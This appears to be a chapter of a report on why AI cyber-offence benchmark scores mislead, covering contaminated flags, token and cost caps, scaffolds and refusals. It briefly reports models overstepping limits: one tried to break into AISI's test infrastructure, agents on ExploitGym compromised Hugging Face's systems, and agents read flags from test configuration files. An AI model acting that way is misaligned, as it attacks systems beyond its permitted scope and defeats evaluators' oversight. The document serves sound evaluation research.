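If every model's score were 20 points too high, the ranking would still be correct, and a government could still use it to decide which of two models needs tighter safeguards. It can't do that if correcting the scores changes the models' order.

The correction did change the order in Milner and colleagues' test. The rank correlation between the original and corrected scores was 0.60 overall, where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the orders were unrelated. It was 0.88 on Cybench but −0.06 on the Hack The Box set.

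This reshuffling is less alarming than it sounds, because there were only six models, all of them strong, and corrections that differ by a few points can reorder models with close scores. The corrections also varied far more by test set than by model. Comparing two models on different test sets therefore looks risky, but a large gap between two models on the same set probably survives correction. In *CTFusion*, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked in the same order on old and live challenges.

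Removing the tainted flags can also rank models wrongly. With no instruction about cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each captured 19 flags in Kouremetis and colleagues' test. Only 8 of Opus 4.8's were clean, against 15 of GPT-5.5's, so a clean-only score makes Opus 4.8 look about half as capable. But under the plain rule against cheating, Opus 4.8 had 20 clean solves and GPT-5.5 had 17. The first clean-only score had mostly measured how readily each model looked things up. It is better to prevent shortcuts and rerun the test than to subtract the tainted flags afterwards.

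Testers also can't solve the problem by deleting a few bad challenges. In the CTF-ABACUS study, only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models. Of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, a third had both supported and unsupported solves, even when reasoned answers counted as support.

### When a shortcut is a real attack

Reading an exposed flag can be a legitimate solution. In the Cybench challenge "Back to the Past," a website's owner has accidentally published the folder that records every past version of the site's code, and the intended solution is to download the folder and read the flag in an old version. In another challenge, reading a file left open by mistake might count as a shortcut.

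Real intruders look for such mistakes all the time, and the "guest" login in the Wiz incident was one. AISI describes a more elaborate case, where a misconfiguration let an ordinary user reach other people's data in five steps. A frontier model found the route for less than £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding such mistakes is therefore a useful skill in real attacks, even if it spoils a challenge meant to test something else.

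A solve is evidence of real attacking ability only if the agent used an opening that could exist on a real target. CAISI found that agents had read a Cybench flag in the test's own configuration file. A real target, such as a hospital, has no such file, so that solve isn't evidence that the agents could break into one. If they had found a password in a file on the target server, the solve would be good evidence, even if the challenge writer hadn't intended it. CTF-ABACUS does not sort its 151 exposed flags by this criterion, so we don't know how many of them inflate the score.

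A similar distinction applies to looked-up solutions, which inflate a score mainly when it is used to predict success against targets whose flaws nobody has published. An intruder attacking an unpatched server will normally search for published attack code, so an agent that can find and use such code is more dangerous. But no write-up explains how to break into a particular company's custom-built website.

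Some cases are harder to classify. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, a test in which agents must exploit a specified flaw, at least 4.8% of logs contained a success by some other means. In one, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request that would trap a server in an endless loop, but instead it sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding. This isn't evidence that GPT-4o could exploit the flaw, but it did knock the server offline, which is all that some attackers want. How well the same attack would work elsewhere depends on whether the server limits the data it accepts.

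In the most extreme cases, an agent attacks the test or its surroundings. AISI once set up a task wrongly, which made it unsolvable. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to break into AISI's test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI believes the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions an incident in which agents taking a test called ExploitGym compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. A flag obtained that way should score zero, but the break-in is stronger evidence of per-target success than the flag, because nobody had built Hugging Face's systems to be broken into.

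### Flaws too recent to remember

The best-documented recent case in which a model may have recalled answers is GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. The benchmark consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the agent gets the vulnerable code, a short description and the fix, and has to build a working attack. It can earn partial credit for sixteen milestones, pooled over five attempts, and gets full marks if any attempt lets it run code of its choice. Official testers have also used ExploitBench to compare models, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

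GPT-6 Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated this result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the 2023 V8 flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one, catalogued in 2024, and got in through that. An attacker could do the same to someone still running that old version of V8, but the remembered flaw wouldn't work against an up-to-date browser.

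OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. OpenAI's launch page gives the scores:

| Model | ExploitBench | 20 recent flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

The second figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is too low because the benchmark stopped each run after 300 turns. With looser limits, the model scored 11.5%.

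Memory probably doesn't explain all of GPT-6 Astra's 61-point drop, because the new test is also harder in other ways. Some of the recent flaws may not allow an agent to run its own code under the test's conditions, so a score of 100% may be impossible. The agent is supposed to use the specified flaw, which rules out the substitution that worked on the old test. It also has to attack official releases of Chrome, whereas the old test used V8 on its own. The scoring seems to differ too. The old test credits the best of five attempts, but the new score of 39.0% equals 7.8 of 20 flaws, which looks like an average over repeated attempts. Contamination could account for anywhere from very little to most of the 61 points.

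GPT-6 Astra scored about 1.3 times as much as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the old test. On the recent flaws it scored 3.4 times as much, even though GPT-5.6 Sol had looser limits. The old test may have overstated what both models could do with a new flaw, but it understated the improvement between them, partly because GPT-6 Astra had no room left to score higher.

GPT-6 Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws while working on the recent ones, and it can't have remembered those. It also can't have remembered the answers to two other sets that OpenAI used. One of them, SRE-Bench, has 262 programs compiled from 19 pieces of privately written software, and the agent has to work out what each program does without seeing the source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is strong evidence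 of skill at reverse engineering, though that is only one part of breaking into a system.

Sandbox Bench comes closer to a break-in. It has 22 CTF-style challenges built on flaws in software similar to what OpenAI uses internally, all but one previously unknown. GPT-6 Astra recovered 10 of the flags and GPT-5.6 Sol recovered one. Contamination can't explain the difference, because there was no published solution for the models to remember or look up. It also can't easily explain the near-perfect scores on AISI's private suite, or GPT-5's 25th place in a live competition.

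CTF writers reuse tricks, so even a new challenge can resemble old ones. A model that has read thousands of write-ups will recognise many of these tricks. I wouldn't count that as inflating the score. Human experts learn in much the same way, and a trick that a model can apply to an unfamiliar challenge may also work on a real system with the same kind of flaw.

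## Limits on tokens, time and money

Every test limits the tokens, turns, time or money an agent can use. These limits make scores understate an agent's real ability whenever an attacker would have let it continue. In the parcel-tracking example, an agent cut off while fixing its query would score 0, the same as one that never found the flaw.

Token limits can have a very large effect on scores. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes an agent that passed 1 of 48 runs with a budget of 115,000 output tokens, because it kept using up the budget before writing anything. With twice the budget, it passed 32 of 62. Anyone who saw only the first result would have concluded that the model couldn't do the work.

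An agent that hits a limit hasn't necessarily failed because of it. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached the token limit on about 81% of the Cybench challenges it failed, yet allowing it 5 million tokens brought almost no extra solves. The model was using tokens without getting closer to the flag. To find out whether the limit caused a failure, a tester has to raise the limit.

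### Why long tasks suffer first

A challenge that takes an expert ten hours usually involves more files, commands and dead ends than one that takes ten minutes. For each of 78 CTF tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the time a skilled human would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve the task. The token count rose as a power of the human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that would take a human ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens.

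Suppose that an hour-long challenge needs at least 500,000 tokens and that the minimum rises in proportion to the challenge's length (an exponent of 1). A 12-hour challenge then needs at least 6 million tokens. An agent capped at 2.5 million can make a full attempt at the hour-long challenge but can't solve the 12-hour one, however skilled it is.

The time a task takes a human is only loosely related to the number of tokens an AI uses, though. Claude Mythos Preview solved even AISI's longest tasks, of up to 12 hours, within 2.5 million tokens. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, which imply a much steeper rise than its own exponent. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a modest correlation (0.32) between human ratings of difficulty and token use on 500 software tasks. About 7% of the tasks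 rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Those tasks cover a fairly narrow range of lengths, which makes any trend harder to see. Human time seems to be a reasonable guide to which group of tasks a token cap will affect, but a poor guide to whether it will affect a particular task.

### A score for every budget

Testers can avoid choosing one cap by letting each attempt run to a generous limit and noting how many tokens the agent had used when it captured the flag. They can then work out the score for any smaller budget *t*:

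score at *t* = (attempts that captured the flag within *t* tokens) ÷ (all attempts)

Suppose an agent makes five attempts. Three succeed, after 1 million, 4 million and 30 million tokens, and two fail. The score is 20% at a budget of 2.5 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million. All three scores are correct, and plotted against budget, they form a *capability curve*. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. If it has been flat for a while, more tokens probably won't help unless something else changes, such as the scaffold.

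*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's results, plots success rate against token budget for ten models. The models attempted 71 of AISI's CTF tasks, with five attempts per task and a cap of 50 million tokens. The paper counts a curve as still rising if, over the last doubling of the budget, success rose at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. All ten models' curves met that threshold.

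That is a low threshold, because with 355 attempts per model, a model can meet it by capturing just two flags between 25 and 50 million tokens. The result shows that none of the models had clearly run out of tasks it could solve, but not how much higher any of their scores would have gone with more tokens.

Readers can't place most published scores on a curve of score against budget. McFadyen and colleagues went through 61 system cards, papers, leaderboards and similar sources for the benchmarks they used, most of which were outside security. Of these sources, 42 stated no token limit, 47 no time limit and 57 no limit on turns. A low score from such a source could mean that the model was weak or that the budget was small.

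### Raising the cap to 50 million tokens

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments that AISI and Irregular had each run on part of their private test suites. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can't process that much text at once, so AISI gave its agents a tool that condensed their earlier work, and Irregular did something similar.

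Models solved about 8% of AISI's 71 tasks, or about six, only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI concluded that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the budgets that testers typically allowed.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points for each of 4.6 doublings. The first 5 points would take about 2 million extra tokens per attempt, the last 5 about 25 million, and another 5 about 50 million more. The pattern can't continue forever, since no score can pass 100%.

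These budgets are small for an attacker. An attempt in AISI's tests cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to $20 for most of the hard ones, with a few near $100. Testers spend more because they need many tasks and several attempts at each, but 355 attempts at $10 each cost only $3,550 per model.

Even long runs can finish overnight, and a criminal can easily leave an agent running that long. Bowley's *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* reports that the best run by Claude Opus 4.6 on one of AISI's cyber ranges used 100 million tokens, cost about $80 and took around 10 hours. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a harder range at 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50. Some benchmarks allow much less time. TerminalBench, a test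 of command-line work, has a median limit of 15 minutes per task. A limit in minutes also penalises a model whose provider has slow servers.

AISI says that it had too few runs in March to pin down true success rates, and that it couldn't fully separate the models' contribution from the scaffolds'. The small number of runs casts more doubt on the exact shape of the curves than on the finding that they rise. The overlap between model and scaffold matters less for elicited capability, because an attacker can use a good scaffold too.

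### Time horizons depend on the cap

If a cap mostly removes long tasks, raising it should greatly increase a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a stated reliability. AISI found this in a mid-2026 follow-up. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that Lyptus Research, a separate group, found something similar.

| Tester and model | Reliability | Token budget | Time horizon |
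|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, current frontier | 80% | 2.5 million → 50 million | about 2 hours → 14 hours |
| AISI, one recent model | 80% | 2.5 million → 50 million | about 40 minutes → 4 hours |
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 2 million → 10 million | 3.1 hours → 10.5 hours |

In all three rows, each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by 50% to 70%. It is encouraging that the two groups' results agree even though they used different levels of reliability.

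The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite was rated at 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is probably longer than any task the models attempted. The follow-up also used a penalised fit, a statistical method that gives a finite estimate even when a model passes almost every task, but the estimate then depends partly on the penalty. The 2-hour figure looks low, since some frontier models can solve 12-hour tasks within the same cap. This is possibly because the fit uses every task in the suite, so failures on shorter tasks lower the horizon.

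The token cap also affects how fast the models appear to be improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the higher cap and 67 to 91 days at the lower one.

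These differences compound when someone extrapolates the trend. Suppose a government wants to know when models will manage tasks that take an expert 40 hours. A trend that starts at 2 hours and doubles every 79 days reaches that length in about eleven months, while one that starts at 14 hours and doubles every 45 days reaches it in about ten weeks. Neither forecast is reliable, since both assume that a short trend continues well past the longest task in the suite. But a planner who used only the slower, low-budget trend could prepare far too late.

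The trend is steeper at high budgets because newer models gain more from extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues ranked ten models by release date and by how much each tenfold increase in tokens improved their results on the CTF tasks. The two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.94). Newer models also need fewer output tokens to solve a typical task. Over the year of releases that the paper covers, the number fell to about a quarter of its starting level. That improvement shows up even under a tight token cap, so a low-budget test still detects some of the progress.

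### What a success costs

A capability curve shows how success rises with the budget, but someone paying for an attack also cares what each success costs. In December 2025, Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposed reporting the *expected cost per success*, which is total spending on all attempts divided by the number of successes.

One of its examples is a cryptography challenge that a leading model solved in 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81, so a success cost about $224 on average. In another example, a network attack succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success. Many criminals can afford that, so a low success rate doesn't mean the model is nearly harmless.

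Such estimates can be very rough. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If the rate came from that few runs, the true cost per success could plausibly be as low as $200 or well over $10,000. A score of zero from a small number of runs is also hard to interpret. An agent that fails 30 times in a row might still succeed in up to about 10% of runs, which at $4 per run would be only about $40 per success. Irregular therefore recommends stating how much the testers spent before giving up.

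Raising the spending cap on each run can first lower the cost per success and then raise it. In an invented example, an AI attempts a challenge 100 times. With a high enough cap, 2 runs would capture the flag at a cost of $1 each, 8 at $2, 20 at $5, 8 at $10 and 4 at $20. The other 58 would never succeed. Each run stops when it captures the flag or reaches the cap.

| Cap per run | Successes | Total spending | Cost per success | Successes for $1,000 |
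|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | $100 | $50.00 | 20 |
| $2 | 10 | $198 | $19.80 | 51 |
| $5 | 30 | $468 | $15.60 | 64 |
| $10 | 38 | $818 | $21.53 | 46 |
| $20 | 42 | $1,438 | $34.24 | 29 |

With a $1 limit per run, nearly every run stops too early to succeed, but at $20 most of the money goes to runs that would never have succeeded. AISI reports that its own results and Irregular's showed the same fall and rise in cost per success on difficult challenges as the limit increased.

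An attacker with $1,000 and plenty of similar targets should stop each run at $5 and start on another target. That yields about 64 successes, more than twice as many as a $20 cap. A tester who wants to know the model's elicited capability should use the $20 cap, because it reveals that the model can succeed in 42% of runs and not just 30%. The best cap for measuring what a model can do is therefore higher than the one a thrifty attacker would choose. (This assumes that a failed run doesn't make later ones harder.)

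An attacker who needs to succeed at one particular task has to budget for failed runs. In Irregular's cryptography example, $224 buys about 59 runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%, and raising it to 95% would take about 175 runs, costing $670.

### Cost-aware scoring on Cybench

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) applied this approach to Cybench. Each model had three runs at each of 39 challenges, and most had a cap of $2.10 per run. The team then replayed the logs of several models as if the cap had been $0.80.

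| Model | Success at $0.80 | Success at $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

Raising the spending cap cut GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 from 36 points to 20. GPT-5.5 had solved most of its challenges for less than $0.80, so it had little to gain from a higher cap. A dollar limit also favours models with cheap tokens, which makes sense for comparing value for money but not for comparing skill.

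For DeepSeek v4 Flash, which shows the rising half of the cost curve, the higher cap raised the cost per solved challenge from $1.03 to $1.45. Those figures are the cost of all three runs divided by the number of challenges solved, so the cost per successful run is only about a third as much, $0.34 and $0.48. The higher cap added about 12 successful runs for an extra $18.45, or roughly $1.54 each. An attacker trying to save money would have stopped earlier, but few would bother to economise at these prices.

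The median model tested by Milner and colleagues recovered the flag in only 36% of its Cybench runs, with a cap of $3 per attempt. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were both in that group, scored 94% and about 75% here with a lower cap. The $3 cap was therefore probably not the main reason for the low median. Weaker models in the group and a different scaffold are more likely explanations.

Cost per success can mislead when reported without the success rate, because it doesn't show how many challenges a model failed to solve. In Kassianik and colleagues' main comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved challenge, at $0.42, but solved only 9.4% of the challenges. It refused 106 of its 117 runs, and those refusals cost almost nothing.

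### Where a larger budget buys little

For older models, caps probably caused much less error. AISI says that, until late 2025, extra budget rarely changed the results of cyber tests. Many agents lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake, so longer runs mostly cost more and still failed. Low scores from 2023 and 2024 may have understated those models' ability for other reasons, but a larger token budget alone would not have made them strong hackers.

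Extra tokens also help less when an agent can't check its own work. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared ways of using the same token budget on 15 hard programming tasks. When the model could only think for longer, raising the budget from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens lifted its pass rate from 60% to 73%. When it could act on feedback as it worked, the same increase raised its pass rate from 58% to 93%. McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with no such feedback.

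Defensive security work may have the same problem. Kassianik and colleagues also had agents answer questions about past break-ins by searching a company's logs. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending cap, from $2.10 to $4.20, raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%. Agents that had missed the important record often spent the extra money on searches that didn't help.

Attacks usually provide good feedback, because a stolen password either works or it doesn't, but CTF challenges provide even better feedback. In AISI's high-budget runs, the software reported whether the agent had completed the task. An agent looking for an unknown flaw in a real system gets no such report, and may use 50 million tokens searching for a flaw that doesn't exist. The gain from a larger budget on CTF challenges is therefore probably an upper estimate of the gain against a typical real target.

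Some attacks cost more than they bring in. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* quotes a simple model from a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. If a working attack costs $965 to develop and earns $300 from one small shop, a criminal who wants money won't develop it. If the same attack works on 100 shops that run the same software, it earns about $29,000 after costs. A spy agency may not care about profit.

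This economic limit protects many organisations with weak defences. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* gives the example of a software company with 50 employees, which skilled intruders mostly ignore because they have more valuable targets. That protection shrinks as the cost per success falls, which can happen without any gain in the model's CTF score. Irregular notes that a challenge costing $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year simply because the model is cheaper to use.

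## Better tools, training and prompts around the same model

Besides using a larger budget, an attacker can change the scaffold, rewrite the prompts and, if the model's weights are public, retrain the model. The scaffold determines how much of its earlier work the model can see, which programs it can run and when a run ends, so the same model can score very differently in two scaffolds. Testers who do little to improve the scaffold, prompts or training get a lower score than a determined attacker could reach.

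### How a scaffold loses the flag

Suppose the parcel-tracking agent runs in the original InterCode-CTF scaffold. According to Turtayev and colleagues, that scaffold allows ten actions, shows the agent only its last five commands and their results, and cuts each result off after 500 characters. The agent opens the site's main file with its second command but sees only the first few lines. By its eighth command, it can no longer see those lines. It gets the manager's notes with its tenth command and reads the flag, but it has no action left to submit it, so it scores 0 even though it broke into the site. Turtayev and colleagues often saw agents find a flag too late to submit it, so they raised the limit.

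In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of an agent that used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The agent failed about 16 of 36 InterCode-CTF tasks per run. In about four of those, the record of the attempt grew too long for the model to take in. In about three, the model's output was in the wrong format, so the scaffold couldn't interpret it. These two kinds of failure, roughly 40% of the total, are weak evidence about hacking skill, although the agent might have failed some of the tasks anyway.

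Agents also fail in different ways depending on the scaffold. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, gave two models the same 50 command-line tasks in three scaffolds. Each scaffold's typical failure was largely the same for both models. Agents in OpenCode, for example, tended to idle until time ran out, while agents in OpenHands-SDK tended to run out of turns.

Even one setting can change a model's score. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) kept the scaffold fixed and varied the model's settings on 50 CTF challenges. When they doubled the maximum reply length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, GPT-4.1 solved 10 challenges instead of 20. The team suspects that the extra length distracted the model. Some of the drop may be luck, since agents' results vary from run to run, but testing only with the longer limit would have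 given a score of 20%, half of what the same model reached with the shorter one.

### What a simple agent did in 2024

Turtayev's team at Palisade Research got its 95% on InterCode-CTF mostly by removing such obstacles. The agents could see their whole history and up to 3,500 characters of each result. The team installed the hacking tools the model had tried to use and allowed up to 30 turns. It also had the model write down its reasoning before each command and make a plan partway through.

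The clearest comparison uses GPT-4o in both scaffolds. It solved 43 of 85 tasks with the original scaffold and ten attempts per task, and 79 with the new scaffold and only five attempts per task. The published score of 81 used a stronger model, o1-preview, for the plan.

The team then undid its changes one at a time. Going back to ten turns lost four tasks, removing the extra tools lost three, and going back to the old way of reading the model's commands lost eight. Replacing GPT-4o with the much smaller GPT-4o-mini for everything except the plan lost ten, so reading the commands correctly mattered almost as much as using the bigger model.

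Memorised answers might have helped, since an agent using an older model sometimes submitted flags from other tasks. When the team told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, but seven of those were for very easy tasks. Memorisation also doesn't easily explain the gap between the two scaffolds, because both used GPT-4o.

Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, had a similar result that year. Turtayev and colleagues report that its agent design raised scores on one part of a Meta security test from 5% to 100%, and on another from 24% to 76%. These results show how large the error from a poor scaffold has been, but the models were old and the tests fairly easy, so the error may be different today.

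### Why default set-ups fall short

Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR, an evaluation group, that better elicitation changed results on some tasks much more than switching to a newer model version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal more hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had found.

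Testers usually want one set-up that works reasonably well for many models and every kind of challenge, and they keep it fixed so that the scores are comparable. An attacker who only wants to break into online shops doesn't need comparable scores, and can choose the best model for the job, write prompts for two or three kinds of flaw, install the right tools and discard any version that works worse than the last. The default set-up is a fair way to rank models, but a weak guide to what this attacker could achieve with any of them.

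### Eight GPU hours

Wei and colleagues measured how far an attacker could improve an agent on a small budget, without expert help or a stronger model. They took Qwen2.5-Coder and a public CTF scaffold, from which they removed the tool that let the agent give up. The attacker could improve the agent in five ways:

- repeat the attempt from the start
- allow more rounds in each attempt
- have the model read the log of a failed attempt and add advice to its own prompt
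- train the model on its own successful runs
- have the model redesign the scaffold's workflow, meaning the order in which it plans, acts and uses tools

The budget was eight hours of rented time on an H100, a high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36. The unimproved agent solved 58% of the 36 test tasks (about 21) in a single attempt. The best method raised that to about 81% (about 29 tasks), a relative gain of more than 40%. By the standards of late 2026, the model is weak and the tasks are easy, but almost anyone could afford the budget.

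Rewriting the prompt improved results most, followed by repeated attempts and longer runs. But most of the gain from rewriting may come from the repeated attempts it involves. After ten attempts, the agent that rewrote its prompt had solved an average of 29.3 tasks, while the agent that started again without rewriting it had solved 29.0. In the paper's example of a successful rewrite, the model advised itself to stop using brute force and to try adding cryptographic terms to a key, but the solution was a simple shift of the alphabet.

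The two methods that change the agent before the attack matter more against a target that records failed attempts, because the first attempt then needs to succeed. Two rounds of workflow redesign raised the average number of tasks solved in a single attempt from 19.8 to 22.8, or about 15%, and eliminated the formatting errors. The effect of training is harder to judge, because the paper reports that five passes over 33 successful runs improved the model but also counts slightly more unsolved tasks after training (16.8) than before (16.2). A larger data set seems to work better. Milner and colleagues cite CTF-Dojo, a project that trained agents on 486 successful runs and gained up to 11.6 percentage points.

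Self-improvement needs a clear signal of success. The model has no teacher in this experiment, so it relies on the flag checker to tell good runs from bad ones. The checker selects the runs worth training on, signals when a prompt needs rewriting and scores each new workflow on 54 practice tasks. Without it, the model would train on failed runs as well as successful ones.

Wei and colleagues argue that real attacks often provide the same signal, and that an attacker can copy the software a victim uses and practise on the copy. Practising this way works well if the attacker can get the software and knows which flaw to practise on, but less well when an agent is searching a custom-built system for unknown flaws. The agent may report flaws that don't exist and then learn from those false reports.

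### How much scaffolds still add

Newer models seem to need less help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 compares two versions of a scaffold on ExploitBench, the test built on known browser flaws. One was plain, while the other urged the model to continue if it tried to stop early and told it to finish when its budget was running out. Each model could earn up to 16 points per flaw.

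| Model | Plain | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 9.55 | 9.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.02 | 5.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.46 | 3.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.37 | 3.17 |

The reminders added 4% to 9% for the three stronger models and nothing for the weakest, so giving up early evidently wasn't what limited these models. With only three trials per version, some of these differences could be chance.

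*Cochise* (2026) describes the same trend in automated penetration testing research, where simple scaffolds with stronger models have gradually replaced elaborate ones. It adds that small models still need the more elaborate scaffolds, which matters to anyone who can't or won't use a frontier model.

Most of the systematic 2026 evidence comes from ordinary programming, not hacking. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores on software tasks. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models in three full-featured scaffolds and a minimal one. The minimal scaffold did clearly better in five of the twelve comparisons with a fuller one, and clearly worse in none.

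*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models on 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Even with a small overall effect, the scaffold can matter for a particular model. One model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two.

A poorly matched scaffold can cut a model's score by half or more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the HAL leaderboard, which ran the same models in a specialised programming scaffold and a general-purpose one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the first and 34% in the second, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. The same paper describes an agent whose success rate rose from 80% to 100% when its makers cut its tools from fifteen to two.

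These findings are consistent if a scaffold can easily spoil a good model's score but can't easily raise it much above what a decent simple scaffold achieves. In that case, testers of a frontier model should worry mainly about accidental obstacles. But the defence consultancy Booz Allen argues in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that attack scaffolds can "dramatically amplify" hacking ability and that testing models in isolation understates the risk. This could be true of hacking even if it isn't true of programming, because an attack scaffold can include something the model lacks, such as the library of ready-made attacks that helped TermiAgent break into unpatched servers.

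### Cybench scores from 9% to 100%

The spread of recent Cybench scores shows the combined effect these choices can have. All the models in the table date from late 2025 or 2026.

| Model | Tester and set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Kassianik and colleagues, three runs per challenge | 9.4% |
| Median of six models | Milner and colleagues, one run, $3 cap | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Kassianik and colleagues, three runs, $2.10 cap | 74.4% |
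| GPT-5.5 | Kassianik and colleagues, three runs, $2.10 cap | 94.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic, 35 of the 40 challenges | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, 35 of the 40 challenges | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, 35 of the 40 challenges | 100% |

The low median in Milner and colleagues' study is the most puzzling entry. The six models included Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than the Opus 4.6 that scored 100% in Anthropic's test. Milner's team used D-CIPHER, in which one copy of a model plans and hands tasks to others, and kept its default settings. Anthropic's figures come from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 3*, a summary of the card's cyber chapter, lists mostly default settings for Anthropic's test too, plus a tool that lets the model stop and think between steps, so the high scores apparently didn't depend on unusual effort.

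In Milner and colleagues' test, the median model reached the stage of exploiting a flaw in 70% of its Cybench runs but recovered the flag in only 36%. The agents also tried more kinds of technique on Cybench than on any of the other three test sets, which the team interprets as thrashing. With a better scaffold or more money, some of the failed runs might have succeeded, while others might have thrashed for longer.

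The number of attempts also affects the score. *Section 3* gives Opus 4.6's 100% as a single-attempt score, but AI World describes it as pass@30, which counts a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds. A model with a 10% chance of solving each challenge on any one attempt would score about 10% at pass@1 and 96% at pass@30.

The difference between 36% and 100% therefore doesn't show how much the scaffold, the spending cap and the number of attempts each contributed. The comparison is also between a median and the best models, and between 40 challenges and 35. The results under a $2.10 cap make it unlikely that the cap is the main cause, but they came from a third scaffold. Separating these effects would require running the same model on the same challenges in both scaffolds, with a low and a high cap in each, and counting attempts the same way throughout.

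### Refusals and safeguards

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 9.4% is easier to explain, because the model refused in 106 of its 117 runs. It seems to have captured the flag in all 11 of the others, since 11 is 9.4% of 117, so the score almost entirely reflects how often the model agreed to take part. It may have refused the harder challenges more often, so it wouldn't necessarily have solved them all if it had tried.

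Models can refuse requests themselves, but companies also use separate classifiers, programs that detect likely misuse and block the exchange. Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 4.8 block work on exploits by default but allow ordinary searches for vulnerabilities, which defenders need too. Security professionals can apply for an exemption.

The effect on scores can be enormous. On CyberGym, a test with 1,507 tasks, an agent gets a description of a known flaw in real software and has to trigger it. Anthropic tested two models with and without safeguards:

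| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.1% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.8% | 1.0% |

Opus 4.8 is the better hacker of the two models, but it scores lower with safeguards on because they block it more often. Someone who read only the right-hand column would conclude that Anthropic's models were getting worse at hacking.

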